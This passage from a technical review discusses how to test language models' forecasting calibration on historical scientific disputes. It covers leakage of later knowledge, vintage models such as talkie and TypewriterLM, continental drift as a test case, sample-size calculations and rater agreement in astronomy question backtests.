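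Zhang and Stadie, who derived this formula, tested it by continuing to train two copies of one model on nearly identical text about forecasting questions. Only the first copy's text stated the outcomes. This gave the first copy an advantage of about 0.01 with one document per question and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions, where the formula overestimated it, and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes that the training text covered heavily. Famous disputes probably have both features, since people may remember them because the established view lost.

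The bias could also go the other way. A modern model knows what scientists said at the time, and one that closely imitates a scientist from 1920 may repeat the majority view. It would then score badly on every dispute that the majority lost, and a tester could not tell whether the poor score came from bad judgement or from the imitation.

### Removing the knowledge

Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their pretended cutoff and recall relevant dated facts before answering. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with pretended cutoffs zero to nine years before the event, so the correct answer was always "no". Their best prompt raised the share of correct answers from 72% to about 90%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning also raised it, but on questions involving indirect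 effects it cut GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 25%.

Other methods check the model's claims. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes TimeSPEC, which splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, dates each one, and regenerates the answer from those that predate the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead use reinforcement learning to train the model to avoid late evidence. Their method penalises an answer for each claim dated after the cutoff, and rewards accuracy only once every answer in a sampled group is free of such claims. They compared the two methods on predictions of stock rankings, athletes' salaries and the outcomes of US court cases. The table gives the share of claims that drew on information from after the cutoff, for the smaller of their two models.

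| Method | Stocks | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.4% | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| Instruction plus web search with a date filter | 9.8% | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| TEMPO | 2.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

Web search made leakage worse here because pages that revealed the result got past the date filter. The other two methods greatly reduced visible leakage, but they count only the claims that the model writes down. In the forecasting experiment, models whose written reasoning showed almost no leakage still benefited from hidden knowledge.

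After TEMPO training, the model's Brier score was 0.196 on old court cases. Without that training, the model scored 0.293 on cases from after its cutoff, which is worse than always answering 50%. Zhang and Stadie interpret the better score on old cases as genuine prediction from precedent. Li and colleagues treat the same pattern, better scores on old questions than on new ones, as a sign of leakage. According to a later proof by Zhang and Stadie, the scores alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

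Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to remove the knowledge itself while the model writes. They train one small model on material to forget and another on material to keep, then use the difference between the two to adjust the large model's score for each possible next word:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

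Here α sets the strength of the adjustment, which makes a word less likely if it is likely only in the later material. Merchant and Levy tested the method on news articles, mergers and stock picks. It significantly reduced a model's recall of company mergers with little loss of general ability. But it is sensitive to formatting and can become unstable when the small models use a different layout from the large one. Removing everything that followed from a scientific discovery would be much harder, because the consequences appear in so much later text.

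It is also unclear how much knowledge to remove. In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Ye (2026) studied this with models that forecast stock-market volatility, which are small enough to retrain without a chosen year. One model that had never seen data from 2020 still predicted that year well, with a correlation-like score of 0.51, against 0.55 for a model trained on everything. Ye concludes that methods for deleting knowledge should aim to match the retrained model rather than make predictions as poor as possible. A scientific backtest has the same problem, because an informed person would have judged many disputes correctly before they were settled. Without a language model trained only on text from before the outcome, a tester cannot tell whether a deletion method has removed too little or too much.

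## Models trained only on older text, and the case of continental drift

Several groups have trained vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Unless later text leaks into the training data, such a model doesn't know how a dispute was later settled, so a tester doesn't have to ask it to pretend not to know. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913.

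### Building talkie and TypewriterLM

Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as their cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States. They collected books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM's corpus is narrower, with 97.7% of it coming from books in Harvard's library and only 0.13% from Royal Society papers. Some of the books are scientific, but scientists argue mostly in journals, so the corpus probably contains little of any particular dispute.

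All of this text began on paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts transcribed in different ways. With the raw output of conventional scanning software, a model learned only 30% as efficiently as with human transcription. Simple rules for cleaning up the text raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately but insert modern facts, which would expose the model to knowledge it isn't supposed to have. Luo and colleagues instead discarded Harvard books with poor scans and rejoined words that the software had split.

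To keep out later text, Levine and colleagues filtered whole documents with a classifier they built to recognise anachronistic word sequences. Luo and colleagues relied on catalogue dates, and also removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, which can add modern information to an old book.

A model trained this way can continue a passage but is poor at answering questions. Developers normally fix this with thousands of example answers by modern people or modern models, which would bring in modern knowledge. The talkie team proceeded in three steps:

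1. They extracted questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and trained the model on them.
2. They gave talkie new tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues admit that a modern judge inevitably shapes the model's behaviour. After the second step, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

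Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule. Each answer in their training examples could use only words from a single historical passage, plus a few function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions, and kept 287,860 question-answer pairs that a modern model judged coherent. The rule keeps out new words, but a modern conclusion such as "the continents have moved" can be written entirely in words that a writer in 1913 would have known.

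### Leaks from after the cutoff

When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws, two with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier, smaller version of talkie in their text, but to the released model in a caption. They also report that the released model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

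Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to their source. The model gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an early version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts probably came from multi-volume series, a yearbook on mineral resources and the journal of the House of Representatives. The catalogue can list such a series under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated 1789. These leaks are especially worrying for scientific disputes because journals are series too, and later volumes of a journal founded in 1880 could include the papers that settled a question.

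To estimate how much had leaked, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 historical events. Under their looser standard, an answer counted if it contained some correct information that wasn't in the question. The chat version of talkie met this standard for about nine of the 1,025 events after 1930 (0.9%). The two chat versions of TypewriterLM met it for 0.3% and 0.6% of events after 1913.

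These low figures are reassuring only if the models can recall what their corpora certainly cover. Under the stricter standard, which also required the correct year, talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and the better version of TypewriterLM only 6.2%. If a model can't recall most of its training text, the test will also miss most of the later text that leaked in. The standard version of GPT-1900, a model with a cutoff of 1900, was also trained on some later text, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and its developer offers a version without it.

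### The cost in ability

Luo and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones on two sets of grade-school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Nearly all the questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
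|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but trails it by 16 to 22 points. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on the harder science questions, about the same as GPT-2 XL and barely better than guessing, though Luo and colleagues take the match with GPT-2 XL as a sign of nontrivial reasoning. A model that can hardly answer school science questions may give a poor probability on a scientific dispute only because it is weak.

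Part of the gap comes from the questions, which use modern language. When Claude rewrote a set of HellaSwag questions in the prose of around 1800, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's changed from 51.2% to 52.3%. Levine and colleagues also compared talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

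Models with recent cutoffs lose less performance, because the web supplies far more text. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and produced a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. These models approach the performance of ordinary models of similar size, though a gap remains on several tasks. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a yearly series of models, each trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web pages. They learn by filling in missing words, so they are better suited to analysing text than to answering questions.

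A series of models with successive training cutoffs lets a tester ask each one the same question and see whether confidence follows the evidence. The continental drift dispute ran from 1912 to the 1960s, and the available models do not cover those decades. Luo and colleagues list Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, but its developers' page, history-llms, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed no public collections. *GPT-1964* was trained on text from 1900 to 1964, but its maker warns that it is "mostly useless" because it learned too much from newspapers.

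Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger successor to talkie, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text. Two papers from September 2026 show no sign of the release. *Time Machine Experiments* still lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, and the new benchmark Chronologic tests only that version.

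### Surprise in bits per byte

Levine and colleagues also tried to measure how well talkie predicts future events. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" were to the model.

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual token a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3. Adding up the bits for a whole description and dividing by its length in bytes (about one per letter in English) allows a comparison between long and short descriptions:

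bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / number of bytes

In the test by Luo and colleagues, which used events from Wikipedia, talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.605 for events after it. At those rates, a 60-byte description takes about 68 bits before the cutoff and 96 after it. Each extra bit halves the probability the model gives the text, so 28 extra bits make it about 270 million times less probable. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model whose training data probably covered nearly all the events, showed no such rise. In Levine and colleagues' data, talkie's surprise rose most for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

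This is good evidence that the cutoff works for most events. It cannot rule out leaks, as Luo and colleagues point out, because a few well-remembered events barely change an average. It is also weak evidence about whether talkie could have forecast anything, because later news also used new words. A description that mentions a satellite would surprise a model with a 1930 cutoff even if the model gave space travel a high probability.

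Surprise is even less useful as a measure of confidence in a disputed claim. Suppose a model's surprise is 30 bits for "the continents have moved apart" and 32 bits for "the continents have always stood still". The first sentence is then four times as probable, which a tester might convert into 80% confidence that the continents moved. But one rare word could account for the 2-bit difference. People also write down claims in order to reject them, so a model trained on many attacks on a theory will show little surprise at the theory's central sentence.

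### Which 1930?

Historians have criticised the claim that talkie represents its period. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) argue that its corpus of published English text is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and that the team used documents that were easy to obtain instead of building a representative collection. Farr had met the team five months before the release and raised questions about what the corpus would include and leave out. Polay and colleagues also object to the model's bigoted answers and say that nobody has shown it can forecast. This last criticism is fair, because the only evidence the team has offered is the chart of surprise.

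They also ask the team to release the training data. Willison (2026) hoped for the same when he reported the release, and noted that anyone can download the model under an open licence. Without the data, a tester can't check which side of a dispute talkie was trained on. The restriction to English matters a lot for continental drift, because Alfred Wegener, its main advocate, wrote in German.

Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release, found that it often answers as if the year were decades earlier than 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he describes asking 100 copies of the model what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. One reply named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his likely successor. Breen thinks the base model can handle the 1920s perfectly well, and that training on Victorian etiquette manuals moved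 the chat version back in time. A tester who asks it about continental drift without giving a date could therefore get an answer typical of 50 years before Wegener's theory.

### Sounding like 1930 and being right

A model trained only on older text can be built to write what people of its period would have written, or to judge correctly from the evidence they had. These goals conflict whenever people of the period were wrong. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) mentions an early twentieth-century encyclopedia entry on beri-beri. Writers then often blamed the disease on a fungus, but its cause is a nutritional deficiency. A model that imitates the period well should give a fungus as the cause, and that answer should count against it in a test of judgement.

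*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of imitation. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. The correct answer is nearly always what the source text contains. For a question about the fate of the soul after death, for example, the correct answer is a passage from a 1903 theosophical magazine.

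A model imitating someone from the past can lose credit for a correct prediction. One question asks how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have compared smooth-bore guns with the newer rifled ones. Underwood and colleagues rejected one answer written by a modern model, partly because it was too confident that rifled guns would eventually win, which they did. The rejection is reasonable if the goal is to imitate an engineer of 1861, but the same confidence would have earned a good score in a test of foresight.

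The benchmark scores models in two ways, with opposite results. The first uses the probabilities a model assigns to the authentic answer and several false ones to compute a Brier score, where lower is better. The base version of talkie came first with 0.1574, ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, at 0.1607, and talkie's modern twin at 0.1627. In the second, models write their own answers. The table gives scores out of 100 for filling gaps in period passages, writing new passages to fit a context, and knowledge and inference.

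| Model | Filling gaps | New passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie is better at writing like period writers than at following instructions. Modern reasoning models can imitate a period from what they know about it, but they still overdo the old-fashioned touches.

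In the benchmark behind the Brier score of 0.1574, an outcome of 1 means that the answer came from the period source, whether or not it was true. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving every error of the period with complete confidence. If 20% of the geologists who wrote about continental drift accepted it, a model that imitated them perfectly would give it a probability of about 20%, and scoring that probability would test the geologists of 1930. That might be worth doing, as it was for the physicists' error bars, but we would learn nothing about the model's own judgement.

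Making a model a better judge than the average writer of its period would take further training, which is hard to do without hindsight. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the maker of GPT-1900 trained it further on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and had it work out why the old physics fails. It reached 0.58 on its maker's physics test, but the exercise itself reveals that the old theory lost. It would be cleaner to take a model whose training text ends in 1930, train it further on disputes that had ended by 1900, and test it on those still open in 1930.

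No published study appears to have scored a vintage model's probabilities on named scientific disputes. The closest is *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), which measured how often a small model described the Earth as the fixed centre of the universe before and after extra training on old astronomy texts. The rate fell from 3.3% of outputs to 1.9%. The training mainly made the model hedge and speculate more, as medieval scholars did. This suggests that training on a few old books from one side of a dispute may change a model's style more than its position.

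### Continental drift as a test question

Continental drift is a good test case for a model with a 1930 cutoff. The theory was well known by then, informed people disagreed about it, and the dispute ended decades later. Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued that the continents had once formed a single land mass and since moved apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, and to similar fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. His critics replied that no known force could move a continent, and many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk.

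| Date | Event | Before talkie's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Wegener presents the theory in Frankfurt | Yes, in German |
| 1924 | His book appears in English; the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argues that the proposed forces are far too weak | Yes |
| 1926 | Petroleum geologists debate drift in New York, and most American speakers are sceptical | Yes |
| 1927 | The South African geologist Alexander du Toit publishes a detailed comparison of the rocks of Africa and South America | Yes |
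| 1931 | Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, publishes his full argument that slow currents of hot rock could move continents | No |
| 1950s | The magnetism of old rocks suggests that continents have moved | No |
| 1963 | Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explain magnetic stripes on the sea floor as a sign that it is spreading | No |
| 1966–1968 | Most specialists accept that continents move, as part of the new theory of plate tectonics | No |

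In 1930, geologists' opinions on continental drift depended on where they worked. Most Americans rejected it. British geologists were divided, and the idea had more support in South Africa and among some geologists in continental Europe, who had seen the matching rocks or the folded layers of the Alps. An English-language corpus with many American publications will therefore be weighted against the theory. A model with the same cutoff date that was also trained on German and French text might give the theory a different probability.

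The question needs careful wording. One version might be:

> The year is 1930. Some geologists believe that South America and Africa were once a single land mass and have since moved more than a thousand miles apart. Others believe that the two continents have always been about as far apart as they are now. How many chances in a hundred would you give the belief that they have moved apart?

The test question gives the year because of Breen's finding. It leaves out "plate tectonics" because the term came later, and Wegener's name because including it could suggest that he deserves to be remembered. A second version should give the two beliefs in the opposite order, so that the tester can average out any preference for the one that comes first.

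The question is also limited to whether the continents moved, because "Was Wegener right?" has no clear answer. He was right that they moved but wrong about how. He thought they pushed through the ocean floor and that Greenland was moving by metres a year, but the ocean floor moves with the continents, by centimetres a year.

Talkie may not be able to give a sensible probability that continents drift. A tester could instead ask for a yes or no 100 times and count the answers, but the count might only reflect how many of the writers talkie imitates believed in drift. The tester could also describe the magnetism of old rocks, then the magnetic stripes on the sea floor, and ask again after each. A good judge's probability should rise. But the tester has to choose the evidence, and anyone who knows the outcome will tend to pick the findings that mattered.

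The tester must fix the resolution rule before seeing any answers. A reasonable rule would count the claim as true if, by the end of 1970, most specialists treated the movement of the continents as established, and as false if most treated it as refuted. If neither was the case, the tester would drop the question. The result depends on the date chosen. A tester who used American opinion in 1950 would have marked the claim false and given an almost perfect score to someone who put the probability of drift at 5%. The later verdict deserves more trust than most because scientists in the 1980s measured the continents moving, using radio telescopes and satellites.

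Leaked later text is a smaller danger here than for many questions. The later events talkie is known to have learned about are mainly from the 1930s and 1940s, when most American geologists still rejected drift, so leaked text from those years would probably make the model more sceptical of drift. A single misdated journal from 1968, when drift was gaining acceptance, would do more harm.

### What one answer can show

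The claim turned out to be true, so a model that gives it a probability p gets a Brier score of (p − 1)². Here are the scores for three possible answers. The last column assumes that 30% of claims with similar evidence turn out to be true.

| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average if 30% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
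| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On continental drift alone, the model that assigns 0.5 gets the best score, though it may have no information about geology and assign 0.5 to every claim. The model that assigns 0.3 scores much worse, although 0.3 is a defensible reading of the evidence in 1930, when the rocks and fossils were suggestive but the mechanism was missing. Over many similar claims, the 0.3 model would score best (last column).

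A low probability such as 0.05 seems more damning. If a careful judge's 5% claims come true 5% of the time and a careless judge's come true 30% of the time, then a claim that comes true is six times as likely to have come from the careless judge. This assumes that the tester picked the question without regard to its outcome. Someone who picks continental drift because it is a famous case of the experts being wrong is certain to pick a claim that came true, so the outcome gives no information about which judge was careful.

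### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to each of n independent claims. In any particular set, the share that come true will differ from 70% by luck. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), and in about 95% of sets the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of 70%. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the number of claims must satisfy

1.96 × √(0.21 / n) = 0.10

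n = 0.21 × (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 80.7

So the tester needs about 81 claims. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 323.

These 81 claims test the model only at 70% confidence. The same calculation gives 97 claims at 50%, 93 at 60%, 62 at 80% and 35 at 90%, which brings the total to 368. Even a test of that size is weak, because if the model's 70% claims really come true only 60% of the time, 81 of them will reveal the difference only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 170 claims at that level.

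The claims must also be independent, and the disputes of one period often are not. In 1930 the questions of whether continents moved, whether sunken land bridges once crossed the Atlantic and whether the ocean floor was very old depended heavily on one another, and a model that misjudged one would probably misjudge the rest. If m related claims share a correlation of r, the effective number of claims is

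n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 81 claims come from 27 disputes, with three claims each and a correlation of 0.5 between claims in the same dispute, they give about as much information as 40 independent claims. The margin of error then grows from 10 points to 14.

It may not be possible to find 81 independent disputes from 1930. Each must have been open at the time, settled since, and simple enough for a weak model to understand. A few are well known, such as whether the skull and jaw of Piltdown Man, supposedly an early human from England, belonged to the same creature. Scientists showed in 1953 that they did not. Most of the disputes would have to be small technical questions from the specialist literature that later papers answered but few people outside the field noticed.

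## Astronomy questions graded by later papers

The specialist literature contains many small technical questions, but someone has to find them and decide how each one turned out. Hui Mao, an independent researcher, tried to automate both jobs for research on the atmospheres of planets that orbit other stars. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests whether a computer system can ask good research questions by checking what astronomers went on to publish. Mao did not ask the system for probabilities, so the study does not measure calibration. It is useful for a calibration test mainly because Mao also checked whether people agree on when a question has been answered.

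### The six steps

1. Choose a cutoff date. Mao used 31 December 2020 and recommends going back at least four years, so that researchers have had time to respond.
2. Generate questions using only papers from before the cutoff. Mao collected 2,512 of these. A person, a program or a language model can write the questions, but each must list the papers behind it.
3. Freeze the questions. Nobody may edit them after seeing the later papers.
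4. Collect the later papers separately. Mao found 1,891 from 2021 to 2026.
5. Retrieve evidence. For each question, software picks the eight later papers whose titles and abstracts are closest to it in meaning.
6. Assign two labels. GPT-4.1 reads the question and the eight abstracts, and may cite nothing else. One label records what became of the question: answered, partially addressed, posed by other researchers but still open, or not addressed. The other records what became of its premise, the published claim behind the question: supported, refuted, weakened, still plausible, or not applicable.

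The labels are separate because astronomers can answer a question by showing that its premise was false.

Mao (2026) first tried this on ten questions in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*. A program extracted claims from abstracts and found 161 pairs that might conflict. A human reviewer checked 16 of them and found only one real contradiction, between two measurements of wind speed on the planet HD 189733b (about 8 and 1.7 km/s). A language model turned this and other weak points in the evidence into questions, which the reviewer edited. Later papers answered two of the ten questions, partially addressed seven and posed one without resolving it. All ten therefore came up in later work, but Mao notes that astronomers observe the planets involved heavily and that the search for later papers targeted those planets by name.

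### Water on HD 209458b

When a planet passes in front of its star, water vapour in its atmosphere absorbs certain infrared wavelengths of the starlight. The water signal from HD 209458b was weaker than astronomers expected, either because the planet had little water or because clouds hid it. *H2O abundances in the atmospheres of three hot Jupiters* (2014) put the water at about a hundredth of the amount expected from a Sun-like mix of elements, and ruled out the Sun-like amount at more than three standard deviations. MacDonald and Madhusudhan (2017), in *HD 209458b in New Light*, allowed for patchy clouds and still found only 1% to 3% of the Sun-like amount.

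One of the ten questions asked whether this low value was real or came from the assumptions in the analysis. Mao reports that by 2025 three independent analyses had refuted the low value. One reanalysed data from the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, another showed that the estimate ranges from low to Sun-like depending on the assumed chemistry of the planet, and the third used ground-based telescopes. Mao does not name them, but *Osiris revisited* (Bachmann, Kreidberg and colleagues, 2025) matches the description of the first. It found that Hubble's instrument errors varied with wavelength, which earlier analyses had ignored. After correcting for this and adding the Webb data, it estimated the water at 0.95 times the Sun-like amount.

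The analysis of chemical assumptions weakens the case for the low value but doesn't establish a different one. *Methods for Incorporating Model Uncertainty into Exoplanet Atmospheric Analysis* (2023) had already reported that estimates from Hubble data alone depend strongly on the model. The refutation therefore rests mainly on the Webb and ground-based data, and it is recent.

The system did not foresee this dispute, which was already under way. MacDonald and Madhusudhan wrote in 2017 that the matter was unsettled because other teams had found Sun-like amounts. The system's original question was also worded as if the low value were correct. The reviewer, who knew the later literature, reworded it to ask whether the value was real, and Mao acknowledges that the refutation could not have been recorded without this change. Mao has published a log of the edits, but the backtest is weak evidence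 of foresight because its best result depends on a rewording made with hindsight.

Only the astronomers stated a confidence in this case. If errors were normally distributed, a result three standard deviations out would occur by chance about once in 370 measurements, yet the Sun-like value now looks right. As with the physical constants, the likely cause is an error that the stated uncertainty left out. But Mao highlights this case because the claim failed, so it can't show how often such claims fail.

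### Conflicting evidence against a prompted model

Mao then ran a larger comparison, with 4,040 earlier papers, 5,754 later ones and 125 questions from each of several methods. GPT-4.1 assigned all the labels, and no person reviewed them. Four of the methods were:

- **Model alone:** GPT-4.1 read a sample of earlier abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions.
- **Conflicts, phrased by the model:** a program found pairs of abstracts with opposite findings about the same object, such as one that detected a gas and one that did not. GPT-4.1 turned each pair into a question.
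- **Conflicts, in a template:** the program put the same pairs into a fixed sentence, with no language model.
- **Random claims:** a program turned the main result of a randomly chosen paper into a question about whether it holds up.

| Method | Some follow-up | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Conflicts, phrased by the model | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| Conflicts, in a template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
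| Random claims | 73% | 11% | 0% |

The model's own questions were broad. Only 5% named a specific object, compared with 95% of the questions it wrote from conflicts. Nearly all of its own questions received some follow-up, but later papers answered them about as rarely as questions about random claims.

Some of the advantage of the conflict questions probably comes from their form. At least one published paper already disputes the premise of each one, so a refutation is more likely from the start. A choice between two findings about a named planet is also easier to grade than a general question about clouds.

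### Memory and foresight

GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, so it may include the papers that answered the model's questions. One of Mao's two tests for this compared the model's questions with template questions, which involve no language model and therefore no memory of those papers. Later papers answered 25% of the template questions and 15% of the model's. Mao concludes that the earlier papers contain clues about which questions will be answered.

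Mao also repeated the comparison with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions per method each time. If the model relied on memory, its results should worsen at the 2024 cutoff, since its training data could not have included papers from 2025 and 2026. The table shows the share of questions answered.

| Method | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
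| Conflicts, phrased by the model | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| Conflicts, in a template | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
| Random claims | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The model alone did no worse in 2024. But 16% is only eight of 50 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%, and the test could easily miss a moderate effect of memory. Mao did find one possible sign of memory. The model alone gave only two refutations, both at the 2010 cutoff, the period whose reversals it is most likely to have read about.

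The template beat the model alone at only one cutoff, 2020, which weakens the conclusion that the earlier papers are enough without a model. The better evidence for foresight is that conflicts phrased by the model did about as well in 2024 as before, with 32% answered and five premises refuted. However, the model may have read early 2024 papers that settled some of these conflicts. Mao has therefore frozen 200 new questions to score against papers from 2027 to 2030.

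Leakage can also come from the papers supplied to a system. In a similar backtest, *Temporal Backtesting for Literature-Based Scientific Discovery with LLM Agents* (Rangelov, 2026) found that the supposedly earlier evidence for four of 11 confirmed predictions included later papers.

### Whether two people agree that a question is settled

All these percentages depend on who assigns the labels, so Mao checked them by having seven raters label the same 90 questions. Five were language models. The sixth was the developer of the question-generating system, who is not an expert in the field, and the seventh was a hired team of professional annotators, counted as one rater. Neither the developer nor the annotators knew which method had produced each question.

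The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that both raters labeled the same way, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two raters who each call a random 90% of questions settled will agree, on average, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.

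The two human raters gave the same label 41% to 44% of the time, compared with roughly 30% expected by chance. With 43% agreement and 31% expected by chance, kappa is 0.12 / 0.69, or 0.17, the value Mao reports for both labels. The table shows kappa for the label that records what happened to the question.

| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| Professional annotators and GPT-4.1 | 0.26 |
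| Professional annotators and each of the other four models | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 and itself, same prompt | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 and itself, with neutral codes in place of label names | 0.57 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two newest models, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, but each had an agreement score of only 0.21 with the professional annotators. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are reliable. Models trained on similar text may share habits about what counts as an answer, just as physicists in the 1930s agreed on a speed of light that was too low. The highest score between two different models, 0.71, is even weaker evidence, because GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed partly by almost never choosing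 "answered".

The kappa of 0.17 comes from a single pair of raters who read only abstracts, and one of them was a non-expert who agreed with nobody. Ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses, so it treats "answered" against "partially addressed" as just as large a disagreement as "answered" against "not addressed". Two astronomers reading the full papers might agree much more often. Mao blames the labels, since the raters disagreed even with written decision procedures and worked examples, but the non-expert's inexperience probably contributed too.

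Disagreement this large can greatly change the result of a calibration test. Suppose a model gives each of the 90 questions a 28% chance of being answered by 2026. GPT-4.1 marked 25 questions, or 28%, as answered, so the model is perfectly calibrated by those labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo marked only two and four, so by their labels the same forecasts have an ECE of about 0.25.

This problem affects any backtest that uses small technical questions because there are too few famous disputes. A tester who needs hundreds of questions should first have at least two qualified people apply the resolution rule to a sample without seeing the model's probabilities. Mao similarly proposes using fewer labels, setting conditions that a rater can check, and measuring human agreement before using the labels to score a system.

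Comparisons between methods are more robust than the percentages, as long as the same judge grades both methods. On a separate sample of 40 questions per method, all three judges (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) marked more questions as answered among the conflict questions phrased by the model than among the model's own questions. Only GPT-4.1 marked more of the template questions as answered than of the model's own. The judges could also all be biased toward sharply worded questions, which this check would not reveal.

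### Predictions that nobody has tested

Better labels would not help with claims nobody has investigated. In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) describe a Sony AI system that predicts unpublished relationships between biomedical concepts, such as a drug preventing a disease. They trained it on research up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and checked its predictions against the following decade of papers.

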